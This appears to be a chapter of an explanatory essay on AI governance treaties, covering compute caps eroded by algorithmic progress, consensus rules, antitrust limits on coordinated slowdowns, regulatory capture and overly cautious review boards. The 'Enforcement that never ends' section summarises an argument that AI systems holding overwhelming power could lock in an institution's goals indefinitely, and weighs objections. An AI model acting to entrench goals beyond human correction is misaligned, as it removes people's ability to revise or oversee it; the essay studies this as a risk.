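The penalties that keep Cedar under the cap also make it risky for Cedar to depart from a cap that no longer makes sense. Suppose that a year after signing, Alder, Birch and Cedar discover that 10²⁷ FLOP is far too high a limit. If any one of them could change the number alone, the promise would never have bound anybody. But if all three must agree, any party that prefers the old number can block the change. Deposits and chip locks make this conflict worse because they restrain a party that has changed its mind in the same way whether it did so out of greed or because it learned something.

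### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed FLOP limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given model halves every year, as assumed earlier, a run at the limit three years after signing achieves what would have taken 2³ = 8 times as much compute at signing. That larger amount is the run's *effective compute*.

Halving is slow by current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI study, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The last column of the table gives the limit that, after three years, would be as strict as 10²⁷ FLOP was at the start.

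| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Effective compute allowed after two years | After three years | Equally strict limit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times the original | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3 | 9 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 60 | 3,600 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |

At the slow end of Barnett's range, the parties could still police the new limit, because reaching it in 90 days would take about 12,000 H100s. At the fast end, a single H100 could reach it in four and a half months, and inspectors could not find every H100.

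The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed to match an older model from the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. Anyone drafting a compute cap needs the second measure, because it describes what a developer can build without breaking the rule. The factor of 3 comes from research published in 2024, before AI did much of the work of improving algorithms, so it is probably too low now.

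A cap might slow this progress, because researchers need compute to try out new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models and found that about half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

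Developers can also get more out of a model without a larger training run. According to Ansari, they can let it compute for longer before it answers, distil a stronger model into a cheaper one, or fine-tune it (train it further on a narrow task), which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. A cap on training runs may not cover any of these methods.

If the parties correct an outdated cap only after it has let Cedar train a catastrophically dangerous model, Cedar can't undo the mistake by deleting the model, because, as Barnett points out, the other parties may have no way to confirm that every copy is gone.

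### One objection is enough

The parties could lower the cap every year, but they would have to agree to it. Rule 18 of the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". It has not produced a treaty since it finished negotiating the nuclear test ban in 1996. NTI's *Conference on Disarmament (CD)* lists only 1998 and 2009 as years when the members agreed on a programme of work, and in 2009 Pakistan kept them from carrying it out.

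The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance, so one state can stop talks before they begin. Members also link subjects, refusing to negotiate on one unless their own preferred subject gets equal treatment. Even without such tactics, consensus is hard to reach among many members. If each of 65 states had an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass only 27 per cent of the time.

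*Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) sets out a serious defence of consensus. Consensus requires only that no state formally objects, so a state can dislike a text and still let it through. Many states also think that decisions about their security will be credible and carried out only if no one was forced into them. Mexico counters that a few states have turned consensus into a "veto power", and states have been moving negotiations to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote.

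A majority vote can produce a treaty, but it can't make the outvoted states comply. The General Assembly route led to a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. In November 2026, 98 states supported or were open to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia were among those opposed. Because the conference required consensus, it could only tell a group of experts to spend two more years drafting, without deciding whether the result would be binding. A vote would have led to negotiations, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might have ignored them.

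A majority vote on the cap is useful only if the outvoted party would rather accept a lower limit than see the agreement end. Ebo and Prizeman describe a newer diplomatic habit in which a state lets a text pass but declares itself exempt from parts of it. Copying that habit wouldn't help, because if Cedar exempted itself from a lower cap, only Alder and Birch would slow down.

### Winners and caretakers

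Some parties will oppose changing an outdated rule because it suits them. Suppose Alder's algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while Cedar's become twice as efficient. After two years of training at the same cap, Alder gets nine times its original effective compute and Cedar gets four times. Replacing the FLOP limit with a limit on capability would remove Alder's advantage, so Alder has a reason to defend FLOP as simple and proven. The UN Charter has a similar problem, because all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any amendment. The same five seats have carried a veto since 1945, despite decades of campaigns by other countries to change this.

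The people who run an agreement can also get attached to its rules. In 1999 the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that staff in international organisations often start to treat procedures as goals. For example, according to one observer they cited, World Bank officials drew up development plans around the data they already collected instead of deciding on goals and then collecting the data they needed. An AI inspectorate that had spent years hiring people to count chips might keep counting chips after the danger had moved elsewhere. Barnett and Finnemore's cases and theory make this plausible but don't show how often it happens.

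### Enforcement that never ends

Human institutions eventually change because staff retire, new staff disagree with the old, and rival institutions overtake them. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do, could remove these sources of change.

They start by arguing that an AI system can store a detailed description of an institution's goals, and that computers can copy it without error. Suppose the institution keeps nine copies of a one-terabyte model, compares them daily, and corrects any bit that differs from the majority. If each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day, the chance of losing even one bit over a million years is less than one in two million.

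AI systems could do the institution's work, including policing, research and judging disputes, so that the institution would no longer depend on people who might come to disagree with its goals. The systems could check one another and use saved copies to restore any that drifted. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider could overthrow it, and copies kept in many places would survive local disasters. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that such an institution could, with high probability, pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

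The argument matters here because most of the world's powers could create such an institution by agreement. AI agents that follow a treaty and also control how their successors are trained would be a step towards it.

One objection is that perfect storage doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. If an AI's values are spread across many habits and rules of thumb, as people's seem to be, new experiences may shift them. Restoring an old copy undoes the shift but also erases what the system learned, and a system that can't learn will struggle against new threats. A second objection is that two systems faithfully applying the same rule about "training runs" could disagree about how it applies to a technology nobody had imagined when the parties wrote it. The institution could consult saved copies of its original judges, but their answers might be arbitrary if the question is far from anything they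 knew.

The argument also depends on AI that reliably does what the founders intended, which developers can't yet build, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. It depends on overwhelming power too, which no party has while Alder, Birch and Cedar can still compete. Founders who had both the AI and the power could lock in a procedure for revising the rules instead of the rules themselves.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could soon lock in an agreement for a million years. They are weaker reasons to doubt a thirty-year lock-in, which would only require AI systems to control enough of the chips and weapons to outlast a few changes of government. A mistaken rule could do a lot of harm in that time.

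### How the ozone treaty changed

The Montreal Protocol is a good example of a treaty whose members kept tightening it. In 1987 it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

They could act quickly because the Montreal Protocol has two procedures for making changes. Article 2 allows the parties to make *adjustments*, such as deeper cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, based on regular scientific and technical assessments. Anyone proposing an adjustment must give six months' notice. The parties first try for consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

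Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol can take effect much faster than amendments. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments*. The Kigali Amendment, which added a group of greenhouse gases, was adopted in October 2016 and entered into force in January 2019, but only for the countries that had ratified it. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* lists six rounds of adjustments between 1990 and 2018. The 2014 scientific assessment found that the ozone layer was healing.

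The parties have reached their adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably helped, because a state that objected knew the others could go ahead anyway. The parties also changed the voting rule to reassure the weaker side. At first the majority had to represent at least half of world consumption, which favoured the biggest users. The London Amendment of 1990 instead required separate majorities of developing and developed countries.

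An AI agreement could copy the adjustment procedure, but it would have to move faster. In 1995, the new rules took effect eight months after the parties decided on them. At Barnett's rates, a cap would loosen by a factor of between 2 and 15 in that time. Separate majorities would be less useful among so few parties. If a lower cap needed a majority of the American parties and a majority of the Chinese ones, Cedar, as the only Chinese party, would have a veto again. Governments would also find it harder to give up control over a technology they expect to decide wars than they did over refrigerants, for which industry was developing substitutes.

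### Ways to leave room for correction

The simplest way to avoid being stuck with bad terms is to let them expire. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in 2001 that states often sign for a limited period when they don't know who will gain most from an agreement, so that they can renegotiate once they find out. One of her cases was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and the Soviet Union proposed that it last indefinitely, West Germany and Italy objected, and the compromise was 25 years followed by a conference on whether to extend it.

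But an expiry date weakens the promise before the date arrives. Under the payoffs used earlier, cheating on the two-year cap becomes worthwhile from the eleventh month. Cheating is deterred only while at least 15 months remain, because the others need six months to discover a breach and nine to punish it. The parties could keep that much time left with an 18-month term that they extend by three months every quarter. If Birch refused to extend, the others would know the agreement was ending and might start racing at once. So every quarter, each party could demand better terms by threatening not to extend.

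Scheduled reviews carry less risk because the agreement continues if a review fails, but for the same reason they put little pressure on anyone. In 1995 the members of the NPT extended it indefinitely and kept their five-yearly reviews. The 2015 and 2022 reviews ended without an agreed final document, and disputes blocked agreement again in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference rules allow votes, but members have never adopted a decision that way. States without nuclear weapons had some leverage over the nuclear powers while the treaty could still expire, and they gave up most of it when they made the treaty permanent.

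A third option is to put the numbers in a technical annex that a smaller group can change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a new law from the full Parliament, but notes that this leaves open how experts would choose the new number. MIRI's draft treaty also allows changes to its FLOP limits after it takes effect. Scher and colleagues wanted as few parties as possible to have a say in those changes, and would start with only the United States and China on the treaty's council. That makes decisions quicker, but either country could presumably still block them, and everyone else would be agreeing to limits they hadn't seen. The parties could reduce that worry by capping how far the annex can move, for example by letting a limit fall to no less than a third of its previous value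 each year. That would keep up with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, but would fall far short if they improved sixtyfold.

Escape clauses let a party break a rule temporarily without ending the agreement. In 2001 Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled such clauses in trade agreements, where a government may suddenly come under strong pressure at home to protect an industry. They found that the clause works if using it carries a penalty large enough that governments don't use the clause constantly, but small enough that in a real emergency they accept the penalty instead of abandoning the agreement. Knowing they have a way out also makes governments more willing to sign.

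Suppose a run above the cap does $5 billion of harm to the other parties, and Alder can buy an exemption for that amount. It won't pay for an ordinary run worth $2 billion to it, but it will for an urgent one worth $8 billion, and the payment fully compensates the others. If an exemption were priced at $1 billion, Alder would buy one even for ordinary runs, while at $20 billion it would never buy one and might cheat instead. By comparison, OpenAI would face almost no penalty beyond a public announcement for using the escape clause in its Preparedness Framework.

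This logic fails for the runs that matter most. In the earlier example, a run with a 30 per cent chance of a lead worth $5 trillion was worth $1.5 trillion to Alder, so it would readily pay $5 billion for permission. Money also can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe. An escape clause would be safer for lesser duties, such as a reporting deadline or a limit on chips per site, than for the cap itself.

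### Treaties with no end date

The draft AI treaty with a 15-member council, described earlier, would last indefinitely. Without a known end date, the parties would have less reason to cheat, but they would also never face a deadline for reconsidering the treaty. They could make the promise to limit training permanent and allow only the numerical limit to change.

Much then depends on what happens if the parties cannot agree on a new cap. If the old cap stays in force, delay favours whoever wants to advance, because better algorithms loosen the cap every month. If the cap lapses, delay favours whoever wants to race. The parties could instead have the cap fall automatically to a third of its value each year unless they vote to hold it. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, the effective limit would rise by a factor of 3.3 instead of 10. If their efficiency only doubled, the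 effective limit would fall by a third each year, and a very cautious party could keep it falling by refusing to vote to hold the cap.

When even that fails, the parties can replace the whole treaty. The GATT of 1947 had no end date, but by 1994 its members had negotiated a successor, the World Trade Organization. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old agreement, so countries that rejected the new terms would have lost their trade rights with both. The old and new agreements were both in force throughout 1995. The United States and China could replace an AI treaty in the same way if both wanted to, but they would need a similar overlap, because a 90-day training run could fit into a gap of only a few months.

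## How agreements are captured by some of their members

A party strong enough to replace an agreement, as the United States and the European Community replaced the GATT, can also make one serve its own interests. An agreement is *captured* when it, or a body that runs it, is made to serve some of its members or the firms it regulates. Leading companies may use the rules to keep out rivals, a powerful state may use the institution against other states, and inspectors may come to serve the people they inspect.

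### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can do things for a company that money can't buy, such as banning new competitors or hindering substitutes for its product. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $3 each per year and brings three firms $100 million each per year. The firms will lobby hard for it, and few customers will bother to object. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since it was created in 1938. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, charged roughly half as much for similar distances. In 1978 Congress passed a law that phased out the board's control over routes and fares.

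Almost every rule benefits some company, so a critic who relies on Stigler alone can find capture in almost any rule. In 2014 Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test, under which anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and plausibly caused the move. They also separated strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where the rule still does more good than harm. They pointed out that companies often capture regulation by weakening it.

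Suppose Alder and Birch persuade the coalition to make every AI developer spend $50 million a year on security audits. That is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The rule may be an attempt to bankrupt small rivals, but it may also be reasonable if a thief could do as much harm with a small developer's model as with a large one's. Capture is the more likely explanation if Alder rejects a cheaper audit that works as well, existing models are exempt, or no newcomer gets approval for years.

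### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies that agree to sell less can raise their prices, and a court may see a joint slowdown in much the same way. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Felstead thought a court might put a coordinated pause in that category.

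Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition produces better results. Felstead thought courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that lost would owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

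The consumers who sued in September are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the slowdown. According to Stan, they do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. In their complaint, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's favourable response as an acceptance. OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

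The companies want an exemption because, they say, a developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and its lawyers will advise against slowing down together. In their view, the law therefore blocks an agreement that might protect everyone. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations and said it would help if the government mediated.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, called the request "a ruse" and offered a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission also had doubts, arguing that new regulations would protect the leading companies from newcomers and that an exemption would also let those companies coordinate with one another (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Most of the antitrust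 experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption too. One cited industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would overtake any law Congress wrote, and preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies because they could easily withdraw it.

These objections are much stronger against the broad exemption that companies have reportedly sought than against Amodei's narrow waiver. A narrow waiver could let companies exchange test results and warnings while still forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or release dates. But a slowdown is largely about what each company will build and when, so a waiver narrow enough to be harmless might not cover the cap that Alder and Birch want to sign.

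| Arrangement | Antitrust position | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to slow down | Little risk, because there is no agreement | Rivals can keep racing |
| Companies share safety research and test results | Probably judged under the rule of reason | Nobody has to train less |
| Each company hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Easier to defend, though one company's failed test can still halt another's work | The companies have promised one another nothing |
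| Companies sign a cap with penalties | Possibly illegal per se | A court may strike it down |
| Congress imposes the cap | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion, but customers can still sue. Companies can also reduce the antitrust risk by keeping to a written agenda with a lawyer present, sending sensitive data through a third party, and letting each company decide for itself what to do afterwards. For firmer protection, an article in Lawfare suggested that Congress copy the antitrust exemption it already gives companies that share information about cyberattacks.

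*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that an American state could also permit this cooperation. Under a doctrine known as Parker immunity, federal antitrust law does not override a state's decision to replace competition with something else. The Sling describes a proposal to use this immunity in New York, where a council would let nail salons jointly set wages and working standards.

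Courts grant this immunity to private companies only if the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises it. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused it to North Carolina's dental board, where practising dentists held most of the seats. The board had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the complaints behind the orders came from dentists and were about the low prices non-dentists charged, and few mentioned harm to patients. These complaints are unusually good evidence of intent, the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Under the immunity rule, California could shield a cap agreed between Alder and Birch, but its own officials would have to review the terms and be able to reject them.

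### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, has accused the leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned officials about powerful models with freely available weights. Sacks and other critics object that rules against such models could entrench the two companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In November, Sacks made the same charge against the legislation outlined in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei had already answered the charge in August, saying that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

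A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP fits that description, since only the largest developers can reach it. Restrictions on free models do not, because they would hinder a cheap substitute for what Anthropic sells, and hindering substitutes is one of the favours on Stigler's list. The restrictions might still be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. By Carpenter and Moss's test, Sacks's charge is so far a prediction, because Congress has passed neither kind of rule. By the same test, companies and investors that lobby against regulation are also engaged in capture if they defeat a rule the public needs.

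In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believed that Amodei was sincere but objected that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by the government's power to impose fines. He predicted that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees they sat beside would eventually apply for those jobs. He expected the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

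Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and has publicly disputed part of its risk report, so comparing METR to Andersen is unfair to METR as it now operates. Karpf's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic was able to drop METR's check on its use of compute halfway through. His observation that the proposals suit Anthropic proves less than he suggests, because a rule that suits one party can also benefit others. A law requiring every landlord to install smoke alarms, for example, benefits tenants as well as the landlords who already have them.

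In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that most American securities brokers have to join. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Brookings (2024) had already pointed to FINRA as a model for enforceable AI standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test models before release. Elon Musk wanted developers, including three or four Chinese ones, to test each other's models. The testers would have expertise and a motive to find faults, but also a reason to delay a rival's release.

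An industry body could pay engineers more than a government agency can and update its tests faster. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, said that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless someone also requires the companies to fix the problems the testers find. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wanted decisions to serve the public interest. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) called for a new expert government agency in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.

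The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), supports the critics. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had failed to police them. The NASD had to fill at least half of its board seats with people from outside the industry.

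Outsiders caught the dealers because the price quotes were available for study, and the NASD changed because a government agency, the SEC, had authority over it. An American body for AI could have both advantages. If the body also included Cedar, no agency like the SEC would have authority over it, so it would depend more on open records.

### When one state controls the inspectors

A state that supplies most of an inspectorate's money, staff or intelligence can use it against the country being inspected. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors, many of them on loan from governments, searched Iraq for banned weapons. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had spied on the Iraqi military for three years under cover of the inspections, without telling the UN agency. Iraq's fear of the inspectors was therefore partly justified. That December, the Security Council replaced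 the agency with one that employed its staff directly.

A dominant state can also remove officials it dislikes. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the chemical weapons inspectorate's budget, led a campaign to remove its director, José Bustani. The United States accused him of mismanagement, but he said the reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty. The members voted to dismiss him, and a year later an international tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful.

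If Washington paid for the inspectors who count Cedar's chips, it would be evidence of capture if they ignored the kind of signs at Alder that had led them to search Cedar, or if Washington knew things only the inspectors had seen. Frequent visits to Cedar would be weaker evidence, since Cedar might have more suspicious sites. The danger would be smaller if all members contributed equally and the staff had permanent contracts.

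### Inspectors who report what the client wants

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a different system in an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. They assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

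This is strong evidence for paying auditors from a common fund, although the experiment changed several things at once and can't show how much the fund alone achieved. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each company hires its own auditor, as in the old system in Gujarat. If Alder and Birch paid into a fund, and a third party chose the auditor, neither could get a more favorable report by threatening to hire someone else. The results also suggest that it is a warning sign if Alder's auditor keeps reporting runs just under 10²⁷ FLOP. An honest developer might also plan its runs to finish just below the cap, so another auditor should recount some of them.

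Rotating inspectors can reveal differences between them. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks, and in 2014 Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. They found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy explained more of the difference. So a gap between two teams is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove capture. Inspectors also take knowledge with them when they rotate out, so an evaluator who needs six months to understand Alder's systems should not leave after eight. Alternating two teams over several years would lose less of that knowledge.

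### A coalition that can stop everyone else

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, with their governments, could stop any other AI project by denying it chips. They could use that power to stop Dogwood from building a dangerous model, but also to stop it from selling a cheaper product or helping people criticise one of the governments. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argued that an unregulated AI oligopoly would have harmful economic and political effects and endanger national security. Newcomers would find it even harder to challenge an oligopoly that has official permission to shut them down.

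Privileges that members describe as temporary may also last. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, while the others gave up the right to build any. All five still have nuclear weapons. An AI coalition that reserved the most capable models for its members until the danger passed would also decide when the danger had passed.

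Dividing votes among several members gives some protection against abuse. If each of the three members had an independent 20 per cent chance of supporting an abuse, it would pass about 10 per cent of the time by majority and less than 1 per cent of the time if all had to agree. But the votes are not independent when an abuse helps every member at the expense of outsiders. Alder, Birch and Cedar would all gain from excluding Dogwood, so even a unanimity rule would not protect Dogwood.

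Outsiders would therefore need a say. The coalition could have the power to halt a suspicious project at once, but the halt would end after 60 days unless a panel confirmed it. Most of the panel's members would come from countries and organisations that build no frontier models. A 90-day run could not finish in that time, and a harmless project would lose two months at most if the panel did its job. The coalition could also publish each decision with its votes and reasons, leaving out technical secrets, so outsiders could check whether it treats similar projects alike. Neither measure would restrain members that had gained a decisive lead together and no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

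Abuse would benefit members less if every limit also applied to them. If Alder had to obey the cap it imposes on Dogwood, it would gain less from lowering the cap without good reason, although it would still keep its existing lead.

Whether the remaining danger is acceptable depends on the alternative. If the race would otherwise end with one company or state in control, a coalition of rivals that watch one another is safer, because a single winner would need nobody's consent. If many developers could instead build advanced AI without disaster, the coalition would concentrate power for little benefit.

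## How agreements become too cautious

A coalition can also block too much even when it doesn't want to favour anyone. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar appoint seven reviewers to approve powerful models before release, and Dogwood submits one that is good at designing drugs. If the reviewers approve it and somebody uses it to design a pathogen, everyone will blame them. If they refuse it, people will die of diseases it might have helped to cure, but nobody will know whose deaths it would have prevented. So reviewers who want to protect their reputations will tend to refuse too often, and leading companies that profit from delay may encourage them.

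Patients with a fatal disease often know exactly which drug they are waiting for. They are an exception to the economist Alex Tabarrok's claim, in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses to approve a medicine, the victims lie in an "invisible graveyard". *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of the agency. In one of them, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA worked faster on diseases with wealthy advocacy groups or press coverage.

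In AI, the organised party would usually be the developer. A developer like Dogwood knows how much money it loses when reviewers refuse its model, and it can hire lobbyists. The patients the model would have helped don't know that they would have benefited. Reviewers may therefore feel more pressure to approve profitable models than useful ones.

### Seven reviewers

The voting rule can greatly reduce or increase excess caution. Suppose each reviewer votes to block 10 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

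| Votes needed to block | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.3% |

If each reviewer correctly clears 90 per cent of safe models but any one reviewer can block a model, the board stops 52 per cent of safe models. Requiring three votes to block a model cuts that to 2.6 per cent, and the board still misses only about 0.5 per cent of dangerous models.

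When one model in ten is dangerous, the single veto is better than the three-vote rule only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 960 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The harm from releasing a model that helps criminals steal credit card numbers is probably below that threshold, but the harm from releasing one that could cause human extinction is far above it.

As with overlapping inspections, these figures change if the reviewers share the same blind spots. If all seven rely on the same test, they all vote the same way, so the board blocks 10 per cent of safe models and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones, whatever the voting rule.

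If 5 per cent of dangerous models can fool every reviewer, those models will pass even if one veto is enough to block them. The board would then need reviewers who use different methods, such as one who reads the training records and another who studies the model's inner workings.

### Drug approval

American drug regulation offers the most evidence of excess caution. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that this had greatly slowed new drugs without measurably improving safety, according to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay critical of regulatory delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the resulting faster access to drugs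 saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000. If these estimates are right, the FDA had been too slow before 1992.

Researchers dispute why reviews sped up. In a study reviewed by Forrest and colleagues, Mary Olson found that the fee system cut average review time by 34 per cent, even after allowing for the extra money and staff. Carpenter and colleagues attributed the change to staffing, estimating that each 100 additional employees shortened approval by 3.3 months. If Carpenter is right, much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than their fear of blame, and hiring more reviewers is easier than reducing that fear.

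The deadlines may also have done harm. Carpenter found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to need serious safety warnings or to leave the market. The FDA disputed this with its own figures, but the researchers stood by their result, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where no formal deadline applied. Regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia issued 18.6 per cent of their approvals in December, apparently to finish pending work by the end of the year. Drugs approved just before such informal deadlines had more reported deaths and hospitalisations. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews led to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients the quicker approvals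 saved.

The FDA normally accepts a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* weighs the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. It puts the best limit at 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, because patients have so little to lose, and below 2.5 per cent for prostate cancer. An AI board that applied one standard to every model could likewise be too strict with a model that reads medical scans and too lax with one that can automate AI research.

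The direction of the bias can also change. From 2010 to 2015, in 81 per cent of the cases where the FDA disagreed with its expert committees, it refused a product they had supported. A study that ran until 2021 found that the FDA approved drugs more often than its committees recommended.

### Reactors and airliners

The losses from blocking a nuclear reactor are also hard to see. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1. A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant runs in its place, about 200 people a year die, but no one can identify which people they are.

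It is harder to show that licensing stopped American reactors. In 1979 the Congressional Budget Office concluded that licensing reform would not affect about two-thirds of the delays, which came from causes such as falling demand for power and badly managed construction. But the office admitted that its method might understate the role of regulation. If a utility overdesigned a part to avoid objections from regulators, and the part then caused trouble, the office would have blamed the utility.

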